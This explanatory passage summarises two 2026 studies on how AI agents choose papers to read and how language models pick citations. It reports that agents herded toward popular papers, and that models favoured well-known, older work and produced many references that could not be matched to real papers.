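AI systems now also choose and cite papers, and two studies from September 2026 examined how. Chupilkin's randomized head starts showed that visible popularity can steer AI agents. Chupilkin also ran a larger experiment without head starts, using 1,000 agents, each a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Every agent saw, in random order, the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. The agents worked in ten groups of 100. In five groups, each agent could see how many earlier agents in its group had picked each paper.

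Agents who saw these counts picked fewer papers, an average of 14.3 compared with 17.3 for agents who didn't. Their picks were also more concentrated, with 13 papers receiving 80% of them in a typical group, compared with about 23 papers in a group without counts. The papers' overall rankings were nearly the same either way (rank correlation 0.95), so the counts mostly drew more attention to papers the agents already favored. The agents' picks correlated only modestly with the papers' real citations, at 0.24 with the counts and 0.29 without them.

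In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which work language models cite. They hid every sentence containing a citation in 1,746 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2025. Six models saw the surrounding sentences and had to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are older than the best models of late 2026. Many of the models' references may not have existed, because the researchers could match only 40% to 82% of them to a database, depending on the model, compared with 87% of the human authors' references.

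Among the references that did match, the models tended to favor well-known work. This tendency was strongest when a citation supported a claim, where the papers DeepSeek-V3.2 chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. When a citation drew a contrast or a criticism, the difference in citation counts was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did. But the papers the models cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices. The very newest work appeared after the models' training ended, but the preference for older papers remained when the researchers looked only at work from before that point.

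The models also wrote fewer contrasting citations, 11% to 17% of the total compared with 19% for humans. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited those people in less than 2%.
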